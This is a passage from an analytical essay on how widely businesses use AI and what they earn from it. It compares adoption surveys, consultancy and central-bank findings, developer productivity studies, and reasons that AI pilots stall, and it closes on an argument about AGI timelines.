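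The most recent figures by firm size come from Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Willison, a software developer, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model rebuild Slok's chart with the data released on 22 October. Averaged over six surveys, as in Slok's chart, AI use had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% among those with 50 to 99. Although an AI system drew the chart, its values are in line with the Bureau's own figures from May and with Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026), which found that more than a third of the largest firms were using AI in early August.

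AI use rose steadily in every size group on Willison's chart from February to October 2026, with no summer dip like the one in 2025. Holidays are therefore a poor explanation for the 2025 dip, unless faster growth hid their effect in 2026. The rise also shows that large firms were not beginning a lasting retreat from AI in the summer of 2025.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Using AI in one function is enough for a firm to count as a user, so the adoption rate can stay flat even if existing users start doing far more with it. The rate can also rise when most users do very little with AI.

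### 18%, 32%, 41% or 78%

There are several official or semi-official estimates of how widely American businesses used AI at the end of 2025. The table combines Allen's comparison of three surveys with the working paper's employment-weighted version of the Census rate.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | someone at each firm | firms using AI in any function | 18% |
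| Census Bureau, employment-weighted | someone at each firm | workers whose firm uses AI in any function | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | individuals | workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, employment-weighted | senior executives | workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, employment-weighted | senior executives | workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

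Much of the spread in survey estimates comes from what each survey counts. Suppose an economy has 99 bakeries that employ ten people each and one retailer that employs 1,000. Nobody at the bakeries uses AI, but 300 people at the retailer do. Then 1% of firms use AI, about 15% of workers use it, and about 50% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it. Surveys of this economy could therefore produce three very different figures, all of them correct.

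Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. The working paper makes it possible to check this, because it weights the Census answers by employment, as the executive survey does. Weighting raises the rate from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. The other 46 points must have some other cause. Allen suggests that executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a government form, or may feel pressure to say that their company uses AI. He adds that firms may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, even with the broader wording.

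The Census figures appear to be too low. The working paper also reports that workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they use generative AI themselves. The Census figure should be well above that share, because it counts everyone at a firm where some people use AI. The Census survey leaves out government employees, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but it is more likely that many firms do not know about, or do not report, their staff's use of AI.

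The highest figure is also a poor measure of how much AI matters to a business. Of the executives surveyed for the 78% figure, 35% said they personally used AI for up to an hour a week, the most common answer. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

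## What companies report earning from AI

Surveys also support the NANDA report's claim that most companies earn little from AI. Since late 2024, consultancies and research firms have surveyed thousands of managers, most of whom reported that AI had little or no effect on their company's profits. But a large minority reported some gain, so the surveys do not support the phrase "zero return".

The consultancy McKinsey surveys businesses about AI every year. Two years of results appear in Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues' *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. In both years McKinsey asked about EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), a common measure of operating profit. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers how many AI experiments companies have put into use and what benefits they see. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys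 chief executives, and ITPro's *CEOs are fed up with poor returns on investment from AI* reports their answers. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the latest figures from Gartner, which advises technology departments and released them in October 2026. The oldest data come from *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) by S&P Global, which sells financial data and market research.

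| Survey | Who answered | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | 1,006 respondents | October–November 2024 | 42% of companies abandon most AI projects before production |
| Singla and colleagues, for McKinsey | 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations | June–July 2025 | 39% see any effect of AI on EBIT |
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and senior executives involved in AI projects | August–September 2025 | 25% have moved at least 40% of AI experiments into production |
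| PwC, reported by ITPro | chief executives | published January 2026 | 56% see no significant financial benefit |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | 37% see any effect of AI on EBIT |
| Gartner, reported by IT-Online | 2,002 technology executives | May–July 2026 | 13% have had significant or transformational value |

### How large a gain has to be to count

Much of the difference between 13% and 39% is because McKinsey and Gartner asked about gains of different sizes. If AI raised a retailer's profit by 1%, its finance manager could truthfully tell McKinsey that AI had affected EBIT, while its head of technology could truthfully tell Gartner that the value had not been significant.

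The same people also give very different answers depending on how large a benefit the survey asks about. S&P Global found that 74% of companies using generative AI saw a positive effect on managing costs, yet 46% said that none of seven business objectives, including managing costs, had seen a "strong positive impact". Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the companies must have reported some help with costs but no strong benefit on any of the seven objectives. A journalist could accurately describe the results at those companies as a success or as a disappointment.

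Most of the 39% of McKinsey respondents who reported a profit effect in 2025 put it at less than 5% of EBIT. About 6% of all respondents, whom McKinsey calls high performers, attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant.

Some of the other 61% of companies may still have benefited from AI. Singla and colleagues also asked people at companies using AI how it had affected profitability over the past year. Thirty-six percent said it had improved profitability, 36% said it had made no difference, 2% said it had made things worse, and 26% did not know. McKinsey's respondents include junior staff, many of whom would not know. The gains that year were mostly small.

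The chief executives PwC surveyed should know more about their companies' accounts than McKinsey's respondents do, and their answers were similar. About one in eight reported both lower costs and higher revenue from AI, and a third reported only one of the two, so a little under half reported some financial gain. ITPro writes that the remaining 56% saw "no significant financial benefit", which leaves room for a small gain, but its headline reports "zero" improvement.

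Gartner's results lose detail through the same kind of shortening. *0% of IT Work Will Be Human-Only by 2030*, from Express Computer, reports that 74% of 506 technology leaders told Gartner in May 2025 that their organisations were breaking even or losing money on AI. That figure combines two quite different outcomes. A company that breaks even on a tool in its first year has already earned back what it spent, and many ordinary investments take longer to do so.

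Gartner also estimates that one in five AI use cases succeeds, and says this rate has not improved while companies have been adding use cases quickly. Its analyst Alicia Mullery said in IT Brew's *Few CIOs seeing transformational value from AI investments* (2026) that the average number of use cases grew by 400% between 2024 and 2025. At a constant success rate, a company that went from ten use cases to fifty would have gone from two successes to ten, and from eight failures to forty. Its executives could well feel that AI was going badly even though the company was getting more out of it each year.

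### One year of better tools

McKinsey asked about AI's effect on EBIT in two consecutive summers, which gives a rough idea of whether returns are growing. The share reporting an effect fell from 39% to 37%, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The share of high performers stayed at about 6%.

Meanwhile, companies were using AI more. The share of respondents whose organisations were scaling it across the business rose from 38% to 44%. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. McKinsey also describes the technologies companies were adopting as increasingly capable.

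Profit effects did not become more common within a year, despite wider use and better models. The EBIT figure is therefore a poor gauge of how fast AI is improving, at least over so short a period. A sceptic can fairly reply that the models may have improved at things companies did not need. The survey cannot settle that, because McKinsey asked whether profits had changed but not what had prevented a change.

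### What S&P Global's 42% counts

In late 2024, 42% of companies were abandoning most of their AI projects after proof of concept (a small test of whether a tool can work) and before production, up from 17% a year earlier. These figures are based on what respondents told S&P Global about the percentage of such projects their organisation abandons. Press accounts have wrongly given the 42% as the share of AI pilots that fail.

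The average company abandoned 46% of its tests. That is closer to a project failure rate but still isn't one, because it counts every company equally, however many tests each ran. If one company drops both of its two tests and another drops 20 of its 98, the average company has dropped about 60%, although only 22 of the 100 tests were dropped. The question also covered every kind of AI. Respondents answered "to the best of your knowledge", so the figures are estimates, not counts from project records.

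S&P Global links the rise to companies' haste. Over the same year, the share of companies using generative AI grew from 41% to 60%, and firms that try many things quickly will drop more of them. Dropping projects can be good management. According to IT-Online, organisations with rules for stopping a weak pilot were 2.3 times as likely to be among Gartner's top performers, though only 31% of technology chiefs had such rules. The rules may not have caused the success, since well-run companies are likely to have both.

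Deloitte asked what percentage of its AI experiments each organisation had moved into production, and three-quarters of respondents put theirs below 40%. This is compatible with S&P Global's average of 46% abandoned, because many experiments are still running. For example, if a bank has started ten experiments, moved three into production, abandoned three and kept four running, it has deployed 30% and abandoned 30%.

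Neither figure measures how much companies earn from AI. A company could abandon nine cheap tests and earn a great deal from the tenth, or put all ten into production and lose money on every one. Deloitte asked separately about benefits, and fewer respondents reported financial gains than gains in efficiency. While 66% said AI was already improving efficiency and productivity, 40% said it was reducing costs and 20% said it was increasing revenue.

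### Hours saved, and who publishes the figures

The most favourable figures concern individual workers. OpenAI's business users save 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to the company's December 2025 enterprise report. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, more than twice the share who saw any effect on EBIT.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to companies, so it has an obvious reason to publicise time savings. McKinsey, Deloitte and PwC sell help with changing how a business works, and Gartner sells advice to the people who run its technology. These four firms benefit most if AI pays off for a few companies and the rest need guidance. They would gain little by telling clients that AI is worthless or that it pays off by itself.

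McKinsey, Gartner and PwC each describe a group of companies that does better with AI than the rest. McKinsey calls its group high performers. Gartner's "vanguards" are the 11% of technology chiefs whose organisations do well and whose chief executives think highly of AI's value. PwC reports that companies with strong "AI foundations" were three times as likely to see meaningful financial returns. The low averages may well be correct, but the advice drawn from the successful minority has weaker support. McKinsey's high performers in 2026 were about 100 of the 1,719 respondents. Nearly three-quarters of them say their companies have fundamentally redesigned work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesign may have produced the profits, or companies may have redesigned their work after AI had started to make them money.

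Whether companies earn anything from the time their staff save is a question for researchers with better samples and nothing to sell.

### What the central banks found

The best evidence of this kind comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. They put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank ran the surveys in their own countries, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. The American survey, the Survey of Business Uncertainty, also produced one of the high adoption rates in the Federal Reserve's comparison.

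These surveys are better than the consultancies'. Their organisers choose firms to represent the economy as a whole. In the United States and Britain, staff telephone executives to confirm who they are, and nobody is paid for answering. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specific groups were impostors. The British team also found that the sales and employment figures executives reported closely matched their companies' published accounts.

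The researchers asked executives how AI had affected employment and labour productivity, measured simply as sales per employee, at their firms over the past three years. Although 69% of the firms were using AI, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

The 89% includes firms that do not use AI. If none of those firms reported an effect, the 11% that did were all among the 69% that use AI, or about one AI-using firm in six. That is still far below McKinsey's 37%. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for companies with over $1 billion in revenue, and such companies use AI more than most. Profit can also rise without any change in sales per employee, for example when a company spends less on outside contractors. But the central banks' sample is much closer to the ordinary firm, so it deserves more weight in a statement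 about companies in general.

The result relies on executives' judgement, and they may miss small effects. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or roughly half a per cent a year. At a firm with 200 employees and $40 million in sales, that is $200,000 in the first year, or $1,000 per employee. The firm would lose more than $200,000 if one medium-sized customer left, so "no effect" may often mean an effect too small to notice. The result also covers the previous three years, which include the months around ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have gained anything from it.

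The executives also expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, but such predictions may not be reliable. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% of respondents at companies using AI reported that it had. Predictions about adoption have been too low. S&P Global found that 47% of organisations had expected to be using generative AI by the end of 2024, and 60% were. Managers seem to have adopted AI sooner than they expected but seen its effects later, though two comparisons are limited evidence.

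### Payroll records and controlled studies

Payroll and government records show what employers did, so they don't depend on managers' opinions. Yotzov and colleagues summarise two studies that used such records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from the American payroll company ADP to estimate that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16%, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. In an August 2026 update, the same team put the gap at 19%. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or employment as of 2024, whether they looked at workers or workplaces.

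These findings can both be true, because a sharp drop among young workers in a few occupations barely changes the average for a whole workforce, and the Danish data are older. Neither study measures profit. A software company that gets the same work done with fewer junior staff is earning a return on AI, though its executives might not describe it that way. But a company may also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them later, in which case the payroll data would change before the company gained anything.

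Other research confirms that AI can make individuals more productive, so OpenAI's figures are not just the result of users overstating the benefits. One study reviewed by Yotzov and colleagues found large gains for customer-support agents at a big software firm. In another, Noy and Zhang gave randomly chosen people access to ChatGPT and found that it made them more productive at writing tasks. Gains like these rarely show up in company accounts, and it is difficult to explain why.

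### From minutes saved to profit

The most direct explanation is that companies do not put the saved time to use. ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* reports a Gartner finding that only 21% of the time AI frees up goes into more innovative work. People may spend the rest taking more care over a report, answering more email, or going home on time. All of these have some value, but a company that pays a fixed salary earns nothing from them directly.

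The same article reports that 3% of organisations have reached their "desired cost savings" through AI productivity gains. Its headline presents this as 3% having recorded any savings, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% who told Deloitte that AI was reducing their costs. The 3% figure seems to show only that most companies saved less than they had hoped.

Other people may have to spend time checking what AI produces. If a sales assistant uses AI to write a proposal in half the time, but her manager spends twenty minutes finding a price the AI invented, the company saves less time than she does. She may leave out his twenty minutes when she reports her time savings in a survey.

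Competition can pass a gain on to customers, so that the economy benefits but no company reports it. When every translation agency works faster, customers soon ask for lower prices, and the agencies' profits may fall back to their earlier level. Sales per employee, the central banks' measure, can also stay the same, because each translator handles more pages at a lower price per page.

Gartner advises companies to expect ten additional costs for every AI tool they buy, on top of training staff and managing the change. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about one in five respondents said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI.

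The following example combines these losses. An insurance company makes $10 million a year in operating profit and employs 100 claims handlers, who each cost it $90,000 a year. It gives them an AI assistant that saves each of them 48 minutes a day, which is a tenth of an eight-hour day and within OpenAI's range. The saved time accounts for $900,000 of the $9 million payroll. Colleagues and supervisors spend a quarter as much time correcting the assistant's mistakes as the handlers save. The company finds useful work for a third of the remaining time, such as claims it would otherwise have hired someone to handle. It gives up a third of that gain in lower premiums and spends $100,000 a year on the tool, training and support.

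| Stage | What is left |
|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $900,000 |
| After colleagues correct mistakes | $675,000 |
| Time the company puts to use | $225,000 |
| After lower premiums | $150,000 |
| After the cost of the tool | $50,000 |

The handlers have saved time worth 9% of the company's profit, but profit has risen by 0.5%. The handlers could truthfully tell OpenAI that they save 48 minutes a day, and their chief executive could truthfully tell PwC that the company has seen no significant financial benefit.

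The finance director might not be able to detect even the $50,000. A single large fire claim could cost more than that, and if nobody recorded how many claims a handler settled per week before the assistant arrived, the company has no baseline for comparison. Many companies also don't know their AI costs. In September 2026 Gartner reported that about 11% of organisations did not know what their own department had spent on AI the year before. In another Gartner survey, 44% of 203 chief executives and senior executives said they struggled to demonstrate AI's financial returns to stakeholders. Some probably have no returns to demonstrate, but others may be unable to measure theirs.

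The proportions in this example are invented. If the assistant made no mistakes, the gain would double to $100,000. If it still made mistakes but the company found work for two-thirds of the remaining time, the gain would quadruple to $200,000 with the same software. With other proportions, the tool's accuracy could matter more than how the company uses the time, so a poor return alone does not show which of the two caused it.

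Both variations assume a tool that saves each person a few minutes at a time. A system that settled half the claims from start to finish without supervision would make up to 50 whole jobs unnecessary, worth $4.5 million a year before costs. The company would no longer need to find a use for scattered minutes, and the saving would show up in its payroll.

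## Why pilots stall: company procedures and missing abilities

An AI pilot may fail because of the company or because of the model, and only a failure of the model is direct evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Pilots can stall because of problems within the company that would delay almost any new software. The purchasing department takes months to approve a supplier, the security team won't let the tool see customer records, nobody redesigns the work around it, or staff prefer to keep working as before. Pilots can also stall because the AI does not work well enough. It makes too many mistakes, forgets a client's preferences between sessions, or repeats an error that someone corrected the day before.

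It is hard to tell from inside a company whether a pilot stalled because of the company's procedures or because the AI lacked an ability. Suppose a tool that answers suppliers' questions keeps giving the wrong delivery dates. The IT department may never have connected the tool to the stock system, or the tool may have had the right records and misread them. The purchasing manager sees the same wrong dates either way and cancels the pilot.

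Some AI tools fail before anyone tests what they can do. Challapally and colleagues report that companies took two to 18 months to go from inviting bids to having the software in place. A head of procurement at a consumer-goods company told them the company was more likely to wait for an existing supplier to add AI than to switch to a firm it did not know. It would probably have waited even if an unknown firm had offered a better model.

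### Two readings of the "learning gap"

Both sides of the AGI argument can quote the MIT report on why pilots stall. Challapally and colleagues write that a company's approach, not "model quality or regulation", seems to determine whether it is among the successful 5%. But on the same page they name the core barrier as AI systems that "do not retain feedback, adapt to context, or improve over time", which is a problem with the technology. Later they call organisational design the dominant barrier.

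Their survey of obstacles also gives mixed evidence. Managers and frontline users at the 52 organisations rated how often they met each obstacle on a scale from 1 to 10. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and concern about the quality of the model's output second, ahead of poor user experience, lack of executive support and difficulty managing change. The ratings measure how often people reported an obstacle, so they cannot show which one did the most damage. Unwillingness is also ambiguous, because some people refuse a new tool out of habit and others because the last one gave them wrong answers.

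The paper plays down the concern about quality because many of the same people, like the lawyer with the $50,000 contract tool, were happily using ChatGPT. This argument is good for drafting and summarising but weaker for longer work. Asked whether they would give a task to AI or to a junior colleague, 70% of people chose AI for quick tasks such as emails, but 90% chose the colleague for projects lasting several weeks.

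It matters which kind of learning the tools lacked. One kind is memory, and engineers can supply a simple version by having the tool read a file of notes before each session. A law firm could record that a certain client never accepts unlimited liability, and the tool would stop suggesting it. The other kind is continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job from experience and feedback. After a year of corrections, for example, a junior lawyer begins to understand what worries the client and can spot a risky clause nobody has warned her about.

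Challapally and colleagues do not distinguish between saving notes and learning as the junior lawyer does. They write that AI agents with persistent memory directly address the gap, and they note that ChatGPT already had a memory feature in testing. If notes are enough, the pilots of early 2025 stalled for lack of a product feature and are weak evidence about AGI. If companies needed something closer to the junior lawyer's learning, the pilots stalled because the AI lacked an ability that AGI would require. One buyer's complaint, "It's useful the first week, but then it just repeats the same mistakes," fits either explanation.

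Kahn wrote in Fortune that the gap lay in people's understanding of the tools, though he acknowledged that executives tended to blame the models. His best evidence for blaming companies is that start-ups, which have few entrenched procedures, were more likely to get a return. But he also wrote that a 5% difference in reasoning ability or in the rate of invented facts can change business results substantially, so by his account the models' abilities matter too.

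ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* (2026) covers a survey by Orgvue, a workforce-planning software company, in which 78% of organisations had seen AI projects fail or get stuck at the pilot stage. Orgvue's chief executive called this a workforce design problem, so Orgvue, like NANDA, is promoting its own solution to the failures it diagnoses. More usefully, the survey also found that 57% of the firms had deployed AI mainly because their competitors had. Pilots started for that reason may never have had a clear task.

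### How small errors ruin long tasks

Kahn's remark about a 5% difference makes more sense when errors can accumulate. Checking an insurance claim against the policy, the customer's history and the repair bill might take 20 steps, all of which have to be right. If an AI system gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the task correctly with probability *p*²⁰. That is 36% when *p* is 95%, 82% when it is 99%, and 98% when it is 99.9%.

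A tool that gets each step right 95% of the time will look impressive in a demonstration of one or two steps, but it will get nearly two out of three whole claims wrong in a pilot because each claim takes many steps.

The same arithmetic can keep a steadily improving system out of use for years. Suppose a system starts out getting 10% of steps wrong, and researchers halve that rate every year. Suppose also that a company will let it work alone only if it completes at least 90% of tasks correctly.

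| Years of progress | Errors per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 59% | 12% | under 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 94% | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 97% | 88% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 98% | 94% | 73% |

The company can use the system for five-step tasks after three years. On 20-step tasks, the system fails every annual pilot until the fifth year, when it passes and the company might hand over the whole job. For 100-step tasks, the company would have to wait until the seventh year. A journalist who counted working products would report years of stagnation and then a breakthrough, even though the error rate fell by the same proportion every year.

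A failed pilot is therefore weak evidence about how far away success is. The 20-step system fails after one year and after four, but by year four it is almost ready. The table doesn't justify confidence in eventual success either, because the continued halving of the error rate is only an assumption. If progress stopped at an error rate of 1% per step, the system would never be good enough for a 20-step task at this company.

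Real mistakes are rarely independent. If a tool gets every step wrong on one unusual type of policy and every step right on the others, it might have the same 5% error rate per step and still complete 95% of claims correctly. The company could send the unusual policies to a person and automate the rest. When mistakes cluster in recognisable cases, a tool can be useful much sooner than the formula suggests.

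### Checking the work and repairing mistakes

Most companies would not let a tool work alone at first. Suppose a claim takes an employee 60 minutes without AI. With AI, she checks the finished claim and, if she finds a mistake, does the whole claim again herself. If her checks catch every mistake, the average time per claim looks like this:

| Claims the AI gets right | With a 15-minute check | With a 30-minute check |
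|---|---|---|
| 36% | 53 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 82% | 26 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 98% | 16 minutes | 31 minutes |

Checking makes an unreliable tool safe to use, and quick checks can make it worthwhile. If checks are slow, the employee would be better off without the tool that gets 36% right. However accurate the AI becomes, a 15-minute check on every claim limits the time saved to three-quarters of the original hour. To save more, somebody has to decide that certain claims no longer need a check, and that decision depends on managers and regulators as well as on the model.

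The AI can also repair its own mistakes. If a system gets 95% of steps right, then notices and fixes four out of five of its errors, it ends up with 99% of steps right. Its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. Errors are easier to notice and fix in some jobs than in others. A program that doesn't run produces an error message, so an AI system can try again until it works. A wrong liability clause in a contract triggers no error message, and the mistake may stay hidden until there is a lawsuit.

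### Software development, where adoption was fast

This may be one reason programmers took up AI much faster than other workers. Their work is already text, they can test much of it automatically, and they can undo a bad change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers used AI daily. About 12% of American workers in general did so in late 2025. Software is therefore a good place to look for what still limits AI after companies have adopted it.

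In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The developers knew the code well and believed that AI had made them faster. Corporate procurement and security reviews can't explain the slowdown, because the developers were working on open-source projects. Either the tools available then were not good enough at this kind of work, or the developers had not yet learned to use them well.

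That result is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial who took part again needed 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, and the interval again included zero. The true gain could be much larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. According to the blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, 30% to 50% of the developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. METR concluded that AI had probably begun to speed developers up, but could not tell by how much.

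The change since early 2025 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models had been part of the problem, because the returning developers also had more practice with AI by then. Surveys can't settle the size of the gain either. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in the value of their work of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their own speed in 2025.

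A study by He and colleagues followed a whole company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests, which are batches of code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. The firm did not limit how much engineers could use the tools. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

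Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of only 14% to 18% from adopting it, and one of those results was not statistically significant.

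The timing of the gain suggests that people and procedures limited it. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing over the following months as they used it more. In a month-by-month estimate, developers' output was 1.51 times what it would have been without AI after three months and 1.99 times after nine, so a three-month pilot would have missed about half of the nine-month gain. But better models also came out during those months, and the researchers could not separate their effect from that of practice. When they ran a placebo test that treated August 2025 as a release month, although no model came out then, they found an apparent rise in output as large as those for the real releases.

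Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The models may lack the ability to work well in large, old codebases. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

The clearest cause within the company was code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company handed much of the reviewing to AI, and the share of pull requests that a person looked at fell from 89% to 68%. Fewer of the human reviews included a written comment. Rough measures of quality, such as how often the company had to reverse a change, showed no sudden drop, though they would miss slower damage.

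*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), found the same kind of bottleneck on a much larger scale. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. They compared three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own. With all three, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code, worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions that people can use.

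The authors explain the shrinking gains with an economic model in which each stage of production combines work from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, at 0.25, which is very low. If the incoming code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight (a simplification), and both start at 1, the output *Y* of a single stage is

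*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *X* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise *Y* by only 26%. Once AI has made code plentiful, more code adds almost nothing until somebody speeds up testing, reviewing or decisions about what to release.

Companies are only partly to blame for this. The gains grew with each generation of tools, from 40% more code changes to 140% and then 180%, and they followed the launches of major models, so better models clearly mattered. People also review code partly because AI writes some of it badly. Code from a model that made far fewer mistakes would need less review, and a model that could review code and plan releases as well as a good engineer would remove the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues similarly write that the constraint may loosen as models improve.

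Even published software may go unused. In a study of four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use during the apps' first three months did not. The study does not establish whether the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet.

### What successful companies changed

The most detailed evidence on work outside software comes from companies whose AI projects succeeded. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examined 51 deployments at 41 organisations. Of the answers about what had been hardest to fix, 77% concerned change management, data quality or the redesign of procedures, and people consistently described the technology as the easiest part. In 61% of cases, the company had already failed at least once.

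One logistics company received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone, and employed seven people to process them. Before AI could help, the company had to remove hundreds of redundant invoice templates. Its experts then corrected thousands of the system's outputs and explained each mistake, while the president asked for a progress report every week. The company began using the system after eight weeks and then needed only two people to process the invoices, although the system was 85% accurate. The president had decided that 80% was good enough, because people could deal with the rest.

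The study also found smaller productivity gains where people checked more of the AI's work. The median gain was 71% where AI handled at least 80% of cases alone and people reviewed the exceptions, compared with 30% where a person approved every output. Pereira and colleagues warn that part of this difference reflects the type of work, since companies insist on approval when mistakes are expensive. In one case, doctors were legally required to review every note the AI wrote, so a better model could not have removed that step.

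These findings make company causes look more important than they probably are. The researchers say they chose only projects that had delivered measurable value. This excluded projects that failed because the model was not good enough, so the technology was bound to look like the easy part of those that remained. Some of the people who praised the technology also worked for technology suppliers, including the executive who called it the easiest part of the invoice project.

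However, the study contains some evidence that the models were part of the problem. An executive at an AI company said people still had to refine a fifth of the marketing content his system produced because the industry could not yet get that last part right. Although 42% of the deployments would have worked equally well with a different model, the choice of model made at least some difference in the other 58%.

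Even when poor data or undocumented procedures stall a pilot, the AI system's missing abilities are part of the cause. A capable new employee copes with both problems by asking colleagues and gradually working out which records to trust. If a company has to spend months writing everything down before an AI system can help, that is partly because the system can't learn the job this way. Better models may need less preparation. Pereira and colleagues found that language models were already fixing many of the data problems that were expected to make them fail.

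### How to tell the causes apart

The most direct test would change the model but keep the company and its procedures the same. A bank that abandoned a customer-service pilot in 2025 could run it again with a 2026 model, using the same data connections, rules and staff. If the new pilot succeeded, the old model had lacked something the job required. To rule out the effect of practice, the bank could randomly assign teams to the old or new model and run both at once.

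The opposite comparison holds the model constant and varies the company. Pereira and colleagues describe a technology firm that launched an AI customer-support system in six months and a large bank that said such projects took it several years, and they attribute the difference to the organisations. That is plausible, but banks face stricter rules and their customers may ask harder questions, so the two projects may have been less similar than they sound.

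A cheaper test is to give a competent temporary worker exactly the same documents, permissions and instructions as the AI tool. If she also gets the delivery dates wrong, the company has not supplied the information the job requires. If she gets them right, the problem is the tool, although its makers may have used a good model badly.

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when a project needs two improvements at once:

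| | Old procedure | Redesigned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Fails | Fails |
| Better model | Fails | Succeeds |

Suppose a project needs both a better model and a redesigned procedure. A company that changed only one of them would wrongly conclude that what it changed had not been the problem. It would have to test all four combinations of old and new models and procedures to learn that the project needed both changes.

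None of the studies of stalled pilots ran such a test. The closest example in the Stanford cases is a translation company that failed in its first attempt to use AI in recruiting and succeeded in its second, which took about a month to build. Before the second attempt, the company redesigned its procedure and put the chief executive in charge. But the case study doesn't compare the models used in the two attempts, so newer technology may also have helped.

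If a stalled pilot succeeded after the company switched to a better model and changed nothing else, a sceptic could fairly say that the old model had lacked an ability the company needed. But the result would also show that the ability took no longer to arrive than the time between the two models' releases.

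## The case that slow adoption shows AGI is further away

Dwarkesh Patel argues that company procedures are not the main cause of slow AI adoption. Companies have committees, security checks and unwritten rules, yet they hire strangers all the time. If an AI could do what a new employee does, he argues, these obstacles wouldn't keep companies from using it.

### Taking on a stranger

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) bases his argument partly on his own attempts to use AI. He reports spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips to post online. Although these are short, text-only tasks, he rated the models five out of ten and went on paying people to do the work. Patel likes AI and runs a small business, so stubborn managers could not explain his disappointment. He concluded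 that they did not explain the slow progress at large companies either.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he turned this experience into a general argument. An AI with a person's abilities would be easier to hire and train than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and shared files in minutes, and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is risky because an employer can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad choice is expensive. Once a company had found one good AI worker, it could run more copies.

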